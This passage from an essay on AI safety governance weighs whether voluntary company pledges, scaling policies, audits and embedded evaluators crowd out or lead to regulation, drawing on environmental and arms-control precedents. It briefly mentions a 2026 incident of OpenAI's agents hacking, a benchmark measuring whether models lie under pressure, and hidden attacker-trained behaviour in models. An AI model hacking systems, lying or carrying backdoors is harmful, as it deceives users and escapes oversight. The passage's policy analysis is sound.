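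The estimates are also rough because the study covered only 26 models. A ranking of chatbots by users' votes had a 62% correlation with capability, but by a standard approximation the true figure could be from about 30% to 80%. The study left out areas without established benchmarks, such as detecting hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model. So its conclusion that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for research goes well beyond what it measured.

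The models the study tested, such as Llama-3 70B, are far behind the current frontier, so its exact correlations are out of date. Developers now routinely report GPQA as a test of scientific ability, which supports the study's conclusion about it. In 2025 some of the same researchers released MASK, a benchmark designed to separate honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

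Companies may now omit safety results more often than they mislabel them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, and that transparency declined in 2025. It also cites research in which improving safety reduced accuracy, which suggests that at least some safety work isn't just capabilities research labeled as safety.

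Mislabelling adds danger only if it changes what people work on. If a company would have done the same research under another name, the label is misleading but AI develops no faster. If a charity pays for the research because it believes the label, the money speeds up AI instead of making it safer. The correlations would look the same in either case. Rules that reserve a minimum share of computing power for safety would give companies a new reason to mislabel, which is why Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish nearly all the results.

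### Have companies kept their promises?

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined a year later. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and paying outsiders who report flaws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gives a company a point for each one if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and question, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

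The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, with 92%, but half of them got full marks because they didn't make models that generate images or sound.

These scores measure public evidence, not compliance. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company that describes its security in detail may help thieves. But a point doesn't show that the commitment changed anything, either. All 16 companies got credit for reporting what their models can do, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require companies to show what they did differently because of them.

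Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework defining intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their promises. It also found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others had addressed serious risks such as the misuse of AI for biological weapons.

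Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories as having broken the promise, including all three Chinese ones.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they say may be natural for such a young field. They also found many of the commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. If so, the number of published frameworks overstates how much companies have promised.

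The most recent broad assessment is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mainly from public documents. Anthropic got the best overall grade, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On existential safety, which covers plans for controlling highly advanced AI, the best grade was a D+ and six companies got Fs. The institute campaigns for stronger action on AI, and the experts chose how to weigh the evidence, so the grades are informed opinions more than measurements. Four companies, including all three that failed, didn't answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

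Together, these studies show a large gap between what companies have promised and what outsiders can confirm. False reassurance also requires somebody to believe the promises and act on them. For example, a government might rely on a company's safety report instead of testing the model itself. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post from the time, observes that people divided companies into those with a safety plan and those without, and hardly looked at what the plans said or whether companies followed them. If decision-makers think the same way, a company gets most of the credit for a framework when it publishes it. But the post is one person's impression, and critical reports from watchdogs have given people reasons to be sceptical.

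### Did scaling policies provide cover for scaling?

The most heated argument about safety-washing concerns responsible scaling policies like Anthropic's, which set out the precautions a company must take before it trains or releases more dangerous models. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and these policies became the model for the Seoul frameworks.

Soon afterwards, Connor Leahy and Gabe wrote that companies were using these policies to "safety-wash scaling". Leahy ran the AI company Conjecture and wanted all progress towards AGI to stop. In their account, many people who work on AI safety privately agreed that it should stop, but publicly praised scaling policies because a stop seemed unrealistic. They argued that this led politicians and investors to conclude that experts knew an acceptable way to continue, and that anyone who demanded a stop was on the fringe. They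 said Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to make a moratorium look extreme. They also criticized ARC, a research group that developed the idea, for calling its version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

Several commenters on the post rejected the charge of dishonesty. One pointed out that somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 without lying. Another suspected that many of the accused didn't believe AI development should stop. A commenter more sympathetic to the post said that a company that has just accepted billions from Amazon has a strong incentive to decide that its models haven't reached the next danger level. Karnofsky later described feeling that kind of pressure inside Anthropic.

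Paul Christiano, whom Leahy and Gabe criticised by name for his silence, published his views the same month. He agreed that a lasting global pause, with limits on hardware, would reduce risk more than even very good scaling policies. But he thought such policies could provide most of the benefit, would appeal to people with a wider range of beliefs, and would make good regulation easier to pass. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that scaling policies were a practical way to get a pause, because they set the conditions for one in advance.

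Later events support parts of both positions. Christiano was right that the policies could lead to regulation, since GovAI has traced parts of three AI laws to them. Hubinger's argument has held up less well. Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own, in some cases because competitors might not do the same. Anyone who read the policies in 2023 as a promise to stop was therefore falsely reassured. The parts that have lasted mostly concern transparency. Companies publish frameworks and test results, and some laws now require them to.

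### Experiments on crowding out

The best evidence on whether voluntary steps reduce support for laws comes from environmental policy. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. They told participants about companies' voluntary environmental programmes, then measured support for stricter government rules. Fairly modest programmes reduced support in all three groups, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part.

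Malhotra explained in an article for Stanford GSB (2019) that a company may do more than the law requires to show citizens, activists and politicians that it is solving the problem, so that stricter rules seem unnecessary. The activists' response is striking because we might expect them to be the hardest to satisfy.

Small government measures can have a similar effect. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on a carbon tax and a green-energy "nudge", which signs households up for renewable electricity unless they opt out. People were less willing to support the tax when the nudge was also on offer, including, in one experiment, people involved in policymaking. The researchers thought the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. Telling participants how little the nudge would achieve and making the tax seem less costly removed the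 effect without reducing support for the nudge.

People's own efforts can also make them feel that enough has been done. Seth Werfel surveyed more than 14,000 people in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident led to a national effort to save electricity. He asked a random group to list the energy-saving steps they had taken, which made them less likely to support a higher carbon tax. The effect was larger among people who had taken more steps.

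Other researchers have found little crowding out. In 2021 Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber reported that getting people to focus on their own green behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. A small step may make people feel they have done their share, or it may make them see themselves as people who care about the issue.

Malhotra's experiments are the closest to the AI debate because they involve companies trying to avoid regulation. But they measure opinions shortly after people read about a programme, and a fall in support doesn't reduce a law's chance of passing by the same amount. Crowding out could also be weaker for AI safety rules than for carbon taxes. Carbon taxes cost voters money, so people may welcome an excuse to oppose them, whereas most voters would pay little directly for AI safety rules. A researcher could test for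 crowding out by telling a random half of a sample about the AI companies' pledges and asking everyone whether they support a specific bill.

The remedy in Hagmann's experiments should be easy to apply to AI. A company that publishes a safety framework can say how much risk would remain, as Christiano did when he said that even very good scaling policies would leave some. Companies that present a framework as sufficient are the most likely to crowd out a law.

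### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of an American company, Union Carbide. A few years later the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental rules that all its members had to adopt. At first the association had no outside inspectors and didn't punish members that broke the rules.

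In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, and that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. They concluded that industry self-regulation is difficult without explicit penalties, because some companies join for the reputation and do little to earn it.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used later data and a method meant to account for differences between companies that join and those that don't. In 2013 they estimated that the programme had raised toxic air pollution at members' plants by about 16%, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. A companion study found that members' plants had fewer accidents. Companies may have focused on accidents, which would embarrass and cost them most, and paid less attention to routine pollution that few people noticed.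 AI companies could similarly prevent failures that customers see while neglecting risks inside the company.

Responsible Care didn't stop Congress from passing stronger rules. In 1990, soon after the programme began, Congress tightened the Clean Air Act, adding limits on toxic air pollution and requirements to prevent chemical accidents. The law might have been stricter without the programme. But after a disaster on the scale of Bhopal, an industry with a clear motive to head off regulation can fail to do so, even with an industry-wide scheme. The association later required independent certification.

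### How much crowding out would make a measure backfire?

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a study of corporate practices and public support for laws, notes that crowding out isn't always harmful. Society may gain from self-regulation because it can be cheaper to run than a law, but the gain may be smaller than a law would bring, and it depends on companies making a genuine effort. A voluntary measure backfires only if the protection it crowds out is worth more than the protection it provides.

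Suppose a voluntary measure on its own would reduce the risk of catastrophe by b percentage points, and a law would reduce it by B points and make the voluntary measure redundant. Without the voluntary measure, the chance of getting the law is p. The measure backfires if it lowers that chance by more than:

**b(1 − p)/(B − b)**

In the first section's example, b is 2 points, B is 15 and p is 30%, so the measure would backfire if it lowered the chance of a law by more than 10.8 percentage points. The table shows how large the fall has to be in other cases, with B still at 15.

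| Risk removed by the voluntary measure | If p is 10% | If p is 30% | If p is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3.1 points | 2.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 2 points | Can't backfire | 10.8 points | 6.2 points |
| 5 points | Can't backfire | Can't backfire | 20 points |

A token measure can do more harm than good even if it drives away only a few supporters of a law, because its benefit is so small that a slight drop in the law's chances can outweigh it. If the law was unlikely anyway, a useful measure does more good than harm even if it removes all chance of the law, because that small chance was worth less than the measure.

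Voluntary measures may delay laws more often than they prevent them. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents an economic model in which companies regulate themselves to pre-empt a government that is ready to regulate. According to an abstract of the paper, self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. Suppose the risk is 1% a year, a pledge cuts it to 0.9%, and a law due in four years would cut it to 0.25%. The pledge removes 0.4 percentage points of risk over the four years, but each year of delay to the law adds 0.65. The pledge therefore increases total risk if it delays the law by more than about seven months.

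This arithmetic weakens the claim that scaling policies crowded out a moratorium. No major government was close to halting AI development in 2023, so a moratorium was already unlikely and the policies could not have lowered its chances by much. They could more plausibly have delayed weaker laws, but California, New York and the EU later passed rules that drew on the policies.

### The White House accord of September 2026

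On 29 September 2026, after the hacking by OpenAI's agents, Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a new voluntary agreement. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, hire independent auditors, and set up board committees to review the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

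The agreement meets the condition that Malhotra and his colleagues found necessary for crowding out, since nearly all the leading American developers joined. It could also have displaced a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which two Republican members of Congress had introduced in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as requiring independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. A legislator who read both texts could reasonably ask why the country needed a law requiring audits that companies had just agreed to.

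However, Duball reports that Trump already opposed federal legislation and that Congress was deadlocked. The agreement itself leaves room for a law, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies also meant the 2023 commitments to last until regulations covered the same issues. Three years later, the United States had another voluntary agreement but still no federal law covering those issues.

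Demands for legislation continued. In October, Baird (2026) argued in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that the industry's own warnings should have ended the debate about whether the government needs to act. Amodei, who had signed the agreement, proposed binding rules in November. Some people do see the agreement as a long-term model. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation, though with unanswered questions.

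The table suggests that if a federal law had a 10% chance before the agreement, the quality of the audits matters most. If the audits remove two points of risk, the agreement can't backfire by crowding out the law. If they remove only half a point, it backfires once it lowers the chance of a law from 10% to below about 7%, a change too small for anyone to detect from the events of a few months. Letting auditors publish what they find would make the larger reduction more likely and give Congress evidence if the companies' own controls didn't work.

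## Do weak first steps lead to stronger ones?

The audits that AI companies promised in September may not reduce the risk much in their first year. But the auditors could learn how to assess AI models, and Congress could later give them legal powers. A weak first step can make a stronger one easier by creating institutions with staff and data, giving people practice at inspecting and enforcing, and showing that companies or governments can act at all.

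A weak first step can also reduce support for stronger ones. People who feel safer stop pushing for more, and campaigners and officials get tired of the subject. If nothing bad happens afterwards, the people who gave the warnings may look foolish, even if others prevented harm by listening to them.

The crowding-out experiments in the last section can't show which effects are stronger over decades, but two treaties that began as partial measures have long enough records to help answer that.

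### The test ban that allowed underground tests

In the 1950s, nuclear tests spread fallout over much of the world. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes radioactive rain in Chicago in 1955 and strontium-90 in wheat and milk in 1959. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban, but they could not agree on how to check for underground explosions, which can look like earthquakes. The United States wanted about 20 inspections a year, and the Soviet Union had privately suggested three. Testing resumed in September 1961.

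In August 1963 the three countries signed the *Treaty banning nuclear weapon tests in the atmosphere*, which banned all tests except underground ones. In the preamble, they said they wanted to end all tests "for all time" and would keep negotiating. The table compares the five years before 1963 with the five years after it, using yearly figures from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*.

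| | Air or water, 1958–62 | Underground, 1958–62 | Air or water, 1964–68 | Underground, 1964–68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 101 | 82 | 0 | 229 |
| Soviet Union | 170 | 2 | 0 | 75 |
| Britain | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| France (did not sign) | 4 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| China (did not sign) | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 280 | 88 | 22 | 315 |

Tests in the air or water fell by 92%. The three signatories carried out 276 fewer of these tests and 221 more underground, which suggests that about 80% of the testing moved there. This comparison is rough because the earlier period includes a halt of almost three years, with a rush of tests before and after it. According to the UN, underground tests release negligible fallout if the explosion is fully contained, but some tests leaked.

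The main argument that the treaty backfired is that it removed public pressure for a full ban. Boyer reports that 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1965. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, disbanded when only 25 came in the spring of 1964. The physicist Bernard Feld later called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster".

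The treaty probably contributed to this loss of interest by putting the tests out of sight and giving an impression of progress. But Boyer also describes other causes. Relations between the superpowers had improved since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so people had some reason to feel safer. Publicity about nuclear power made the atom seem benign, and nuclear strategy became so technical that few outsiders could follow it. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* says the Vietnam War also drew activists away. It describes how the movement revived in the late 1970s, so the treaty had not permanently reduced public concern.

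The Partial Test Ban Treaty also strengthened underground testing, which a full ban would have had to stop. American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the government kept up an aggressive programme of underground tests. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit those tests to 150 kilotons, more than ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Governments did not conclude a treaty against all tests until 1996, 33 years after the partial one. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* notes that the 1996 treaty is still not in force, because nine key states have not ratified it. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have tested since 1998.

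The partial treaty could have backfired by preventing a full ban only if a full ban was achievable. The dispute over inspections suggests that it was not, at least in 1963. More years of fallout might have forced a compromise, but people would have been exposed to the fallout in the meantime.

### How the ozone treaty got stricter

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to reduce their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required a freeze on CFCs and then a partial cut, but only a freeze on halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Governments then tightened the treaty, as described in *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, a page from the American environmental agency. The date for the last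 step in the table comes from Enviropedia's *Montreal Protocol*.

| Meeting | Limits on CFCs in developed countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | No more than the 1986 level from July 1989, 20% below it from July 1993 and 50% below it from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | None by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None by the end of 1995 |

Over five years, a plan to halve CFC use by 1998 became a plan to end it before 1996. By 2011, members had cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals by about 98%, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Success in the making* (2012). The US Environmental Protection Agency expects the ozone layer to recover fully around mid-century.

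Several features of the original text made tightening easier:

- The 50% cut would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the members, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted against it.
- Members had to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from panels of experts.
- If they failed to reach a consensus, two-thirds of the members, accounting for at least half of consumption, could order deeper cuts in chemicals the treaty already covered. The decision bound everyone after six months, and no parliament had to ratify it.
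- Members had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty. A company could not escape the limits by moving to such a country and selling back to its old customers.
- Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply.

The third feature saved time. UNEP timelines show that the deeper cuts agreed in London took effect in 1991, while the London amendment, which added new chemicals and needed ratification, took effect in 1992. The encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol* reports that the amendment also created a fund to help developing countries, which gave them more reason to accept a full phase-out.

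These rules let governments tighten the treaty quickly, but they also needed a reason to do so. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 and soon linked it to CFCs. In 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making them. The push for stricter limits had begun by the time the treaty took effect in January 1989.

### What separates the two treaties

The test ban removed the fallout, which frightened people most, but didn't end the arms race. After the ozone treaty, the problem was still visible. Scientists could measure the damage every year, and the treaty required governments to hear from them.

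The treaties also created different interests. Companies that had developed substitutes for CFCs stood to gain from a complete ban on CFCs, while weapons laboratories that had learned to test underground stood to lose from a complete ban on testing. The two treaties also had very different amendment rules. Any amendment to the test ban needed the consent of all three original signatories, so when other countries tried to extend it to underground tests in 1991, the United States could block them.

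Two cases can't establish a general rule, especially two that people remember because they ended so differently. The treaties differ in too many ways for us to tell which difference mattered most. A better study would take every treaty that began with partial limits and count how many got stricter. But these two cases do show that a weak agreement doesn't always make countries less willing to accept a stronger one, and that a promise to keep negotiating doesn't guarantee progress.

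AI resembles nuclear weapons in one discouraging way, which is that companies and governments want powerful AI for its own sake. Governments had little attachment to CFCs once they had substitutes. An AI rule could also repeat the test ban's pattern if it prevented public accidents while riskier work continued inside companies. Amodei's proposed waiting period is closer to the ozone treaty, because an agency could lengthen it without a new law. It would be closer still if the wait grew longer on a fixed schedule unless legislators voted to stop it.

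### Would an early AI pause make a later one harder?

People who want AI paused at some point disagree about when to start. Those who would wait argue that a later pause would let safety researchers work with better models, that today's models aren't dangerous enough, and that the world may tolerate only a few months of pause in total. If a pause began now and no danger appeared, people might decide it had been pointless. A country that had lost ground to a rival would be even less willing to try again.

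Supporters of pausing now reply that nobody can stop AI development at exactly the right moment. Governments need time to build support, write rules and negotiate, and nobody can say with confidence how dangerous the newest models are. An early pause would also show that a pause is possible, which many people doubt, and officials and companies would learn how to carry one out before a mistake could be fatal.

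The COVID pandemic suggests one objection to this idea of practice. Before 2020, most people accepted that a pandemic might call for strict measures. Governments then imposed them, and many people came to think they had not been worth it. Opponents have had years to organise, so a government might find it harder to impose a lockdown today. On this view, doing something once makes it easier to repeat only if people broadly agree afterwards that it worked.

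Supporters of an early pause point out that lockdowns disrupted nearly everyone's life, while a pause in training new models would hardly affect most people. Governments also learned useful things in the pandemic, such as how to develop and distribute vaccines quickly. And people might respond differently to an obviously deadlier virus, just as they might to a more dangerous AI system. These points are reasonable, but nobody in the debate offers data on whether countries are now more or less willing to act. One participant, who worried that an early pause might backfire, thought there was about a 50–50 chance that it would make a later pause more likely.

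If a later pause would reduce the risk V times as much as an early one, the early pause does more harm than good only when it lowers the probability of the later one by more than 1/V.

| How much more a later pause is worth | Fall in its chances needed for the early pause to backfire |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 50 percentage points |
| 5 times | 20 percentage points |
| 10 times | 10 percentage points |

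If the later pause had only a 30% chance to begin with, the early pause can't backfire in this way unless the later one is worth more than 3.3 times as much. That is possible, since Bostrom's model gives reasons to expect the most benefit from a pause just before launch, and a short early pause may achieve little. But an early pause could also make the later one more likely. If the later pause is worth ten times as much, raising its chances by 10 percentage points doubles the value of the early pause.

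The pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 is a useful precedent because it failed but didn't prevent a lasting agreement. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain paused without inspections, and in 1962 countries carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. In 1963 the same three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, though the Cuban missile crisis had given them a new reason to want an agreement.

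Something similar happened on a small scale at OpenAI in 2026. After its August pause, the company set up procedures for stopping a training run within an hour, and in September it paused again. So far the first pause seems to have made the second easier. But OpenAI's managers didn't have to persuade voters or a rival country, and both pauses followed incidents that were clearly not false alarms.

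### Does one company's practice spread to others?

Amodei thinks careful companies can make the rest of the industry more careful through what he calls a "Race to the Top". They show that a responsible practice is possible and use competition to spread it. He distinguishes this from trying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up AI.

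The spread of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems, is a recent test. In September 2026 Amodei said Anthropic would let them in without waiting for other companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator. A month later OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

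OpenAI was already working with outside testers in 2025, when *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) set out its approach. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The terms had changed by June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

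| | OpenAI, June | Anthropic, October | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR | Six METR staff | Four organisations |
| Access | One model, including its raw reasoning | Similar to an employee's | A scope agreed with each organisation |
| Control over publication | OpenAI had to approve the post | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

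Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the power the company kept over redactions.

The order of events fits Amodei's theory, but another good explanation is that both companies had already promised in the White House accord to hire outside auditors. Amodei's September proposal may have influenced the accord, but in that case the practice spread through politics, not through competition for staff. Google, Meta and xAI also signed the accord, so their behaviour could help distinguish between the explanations. If competition for researchers matters most, the companies that compete hardest with Anthropic for staff should adopt embedded evaluators first and on the most generous terms.

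The arrangement's first results show its value and its limits. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from its July models to be low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that controlled the whole report might not have published that disagreement.

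However, the public can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The concern is legitimate, since a detailed report on how AI accelerates research could help rivals do the same, but it also gives the company wide discretion over what to redact.

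Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's arrangement with Anthropic could do harm. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and that METR is understaffed and has close social ties to AI companies. Unlike a bank, which can't send government supervisors home, Anthropic could end METR's access. To Gyges, presenting METR as similar to those supervisors looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

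Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, but the arrangement's weakness is unusually easy to see. METR has the right to say when redactions affect its conclusions, so a legislator can point to exactly what a voluntary system fails to reveal. The yearly measurements of ozone loss played a similar role for the Montreal Protocol. If evaluators had to keep quiet about redactions, their presence would be more likely to reassure people without good reason.

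### Have voluntary steps led to laws?

Companies' safety frameworks have shaped some state and European laws, but in Washington voluntary steps have so far led only to more ambitious proposals. The employees' letter in July asked the government only to help develop tools for pacing AI. In September Amodei called for governments and industry to manage the pace together, and in November he outlined binding rules that included embedded evaluators.

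Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the July letter was too soft. He argued that phrases such as "security measures" would make readers think ordinary methods could solve the problem. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the objection, accepts that the letter was vague but thinks the vagueness won it many more signatures. He also praises the letter for asking people to prepare for a slowdown without asking them to agree that one was already needed.

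The letter's most prominent signatories soon asked for more, which is evidence against the fear that a mild request would satisfy everyone. This doesn't prove that the letter led to the later proposals. The hacking by OpenAI's agents became public just before the letter, and the incident in September gave people another reason to worry.

We also can't yet tell whether voluntary steps have taken the place of a federal law. One sign that they have would be legislators withdrawing their support for compulsory audits because companies already have auditors. A bill that gave embedded evaluators legal powers and guaranteed access would be evidence that the voluntary version helped lead to a stronger one.

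### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

Someone who thinks weak steps lead nowhere may prefer to demand a halt to AI and then settle for less. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence of a movement's extreme wing on its moderates. A demand to halt AI can help moderates by making compulsory audits look modest, but it can also hurt them if the public and politicians come to see everyone who worries about AI as extreme.

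In two 2022 experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that people who read about a radical group became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, had this effect because they made the moderates seem less extreme by comparison, but radical demands did not. This suggests that demanding a pause may not be enough to make other measures look reasonable, as some campaigners hope it will.

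Leicht argues that demands for a pause have provoked a backlash in Congress. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill for a moratorium on new data centres, moderates called it "idiocy" and "China First" within hours, and the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman did not propose a gentler version. Leicht expects other politicians to condemn a pause too, because doing so is an easy way to show that they support technology and growth.

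He also thinks the effect works less well for AI than for climate policy. A climate activist who demands too much can still welcome almost any law that cuts emissions. But a politician who borrows from the campaign for an AI pause might take only its worries about jobs and pass a measure that does nothing about catastrophic risk.

Leicht's evidence covers only the first reactions to one bill, and two members of Congress still introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits, in July. Demands to stop AI may even have helped the employees' letter. Its organisers avoided the words "pause" and "slowdown" and asked for the ability to "pace" AI, which is easier to present as a middle course when other people are demanding a stop. Organisers of street protests say they helped push Anthropic and OpenAI to discuss a coordinated slowdown, but they have kept some of their reasons for thinking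 so private, so outsiders can't check the claim.

The history of nuclear testing gives the campaigners some support. Many campaigners against nuclear tests wanted an end to all testing and to the arms race, and they got a partial test ban. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later said that public campaigning had been one of the main reasons Kennedy pursued the ban. Their demands seem to have made a moderate step easier, but once governments had taken it, the campaign was too weak to win the next one.

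Leicht would begin with rules on transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection, then build a supervised market for independent assessments. Governments would decide what further limits were necessary only after that. He thinks this could work within months or years. The plan depends on legislators returning to the subject after each step, which the ozone treaty required governments to do but the test ban left voluntary.
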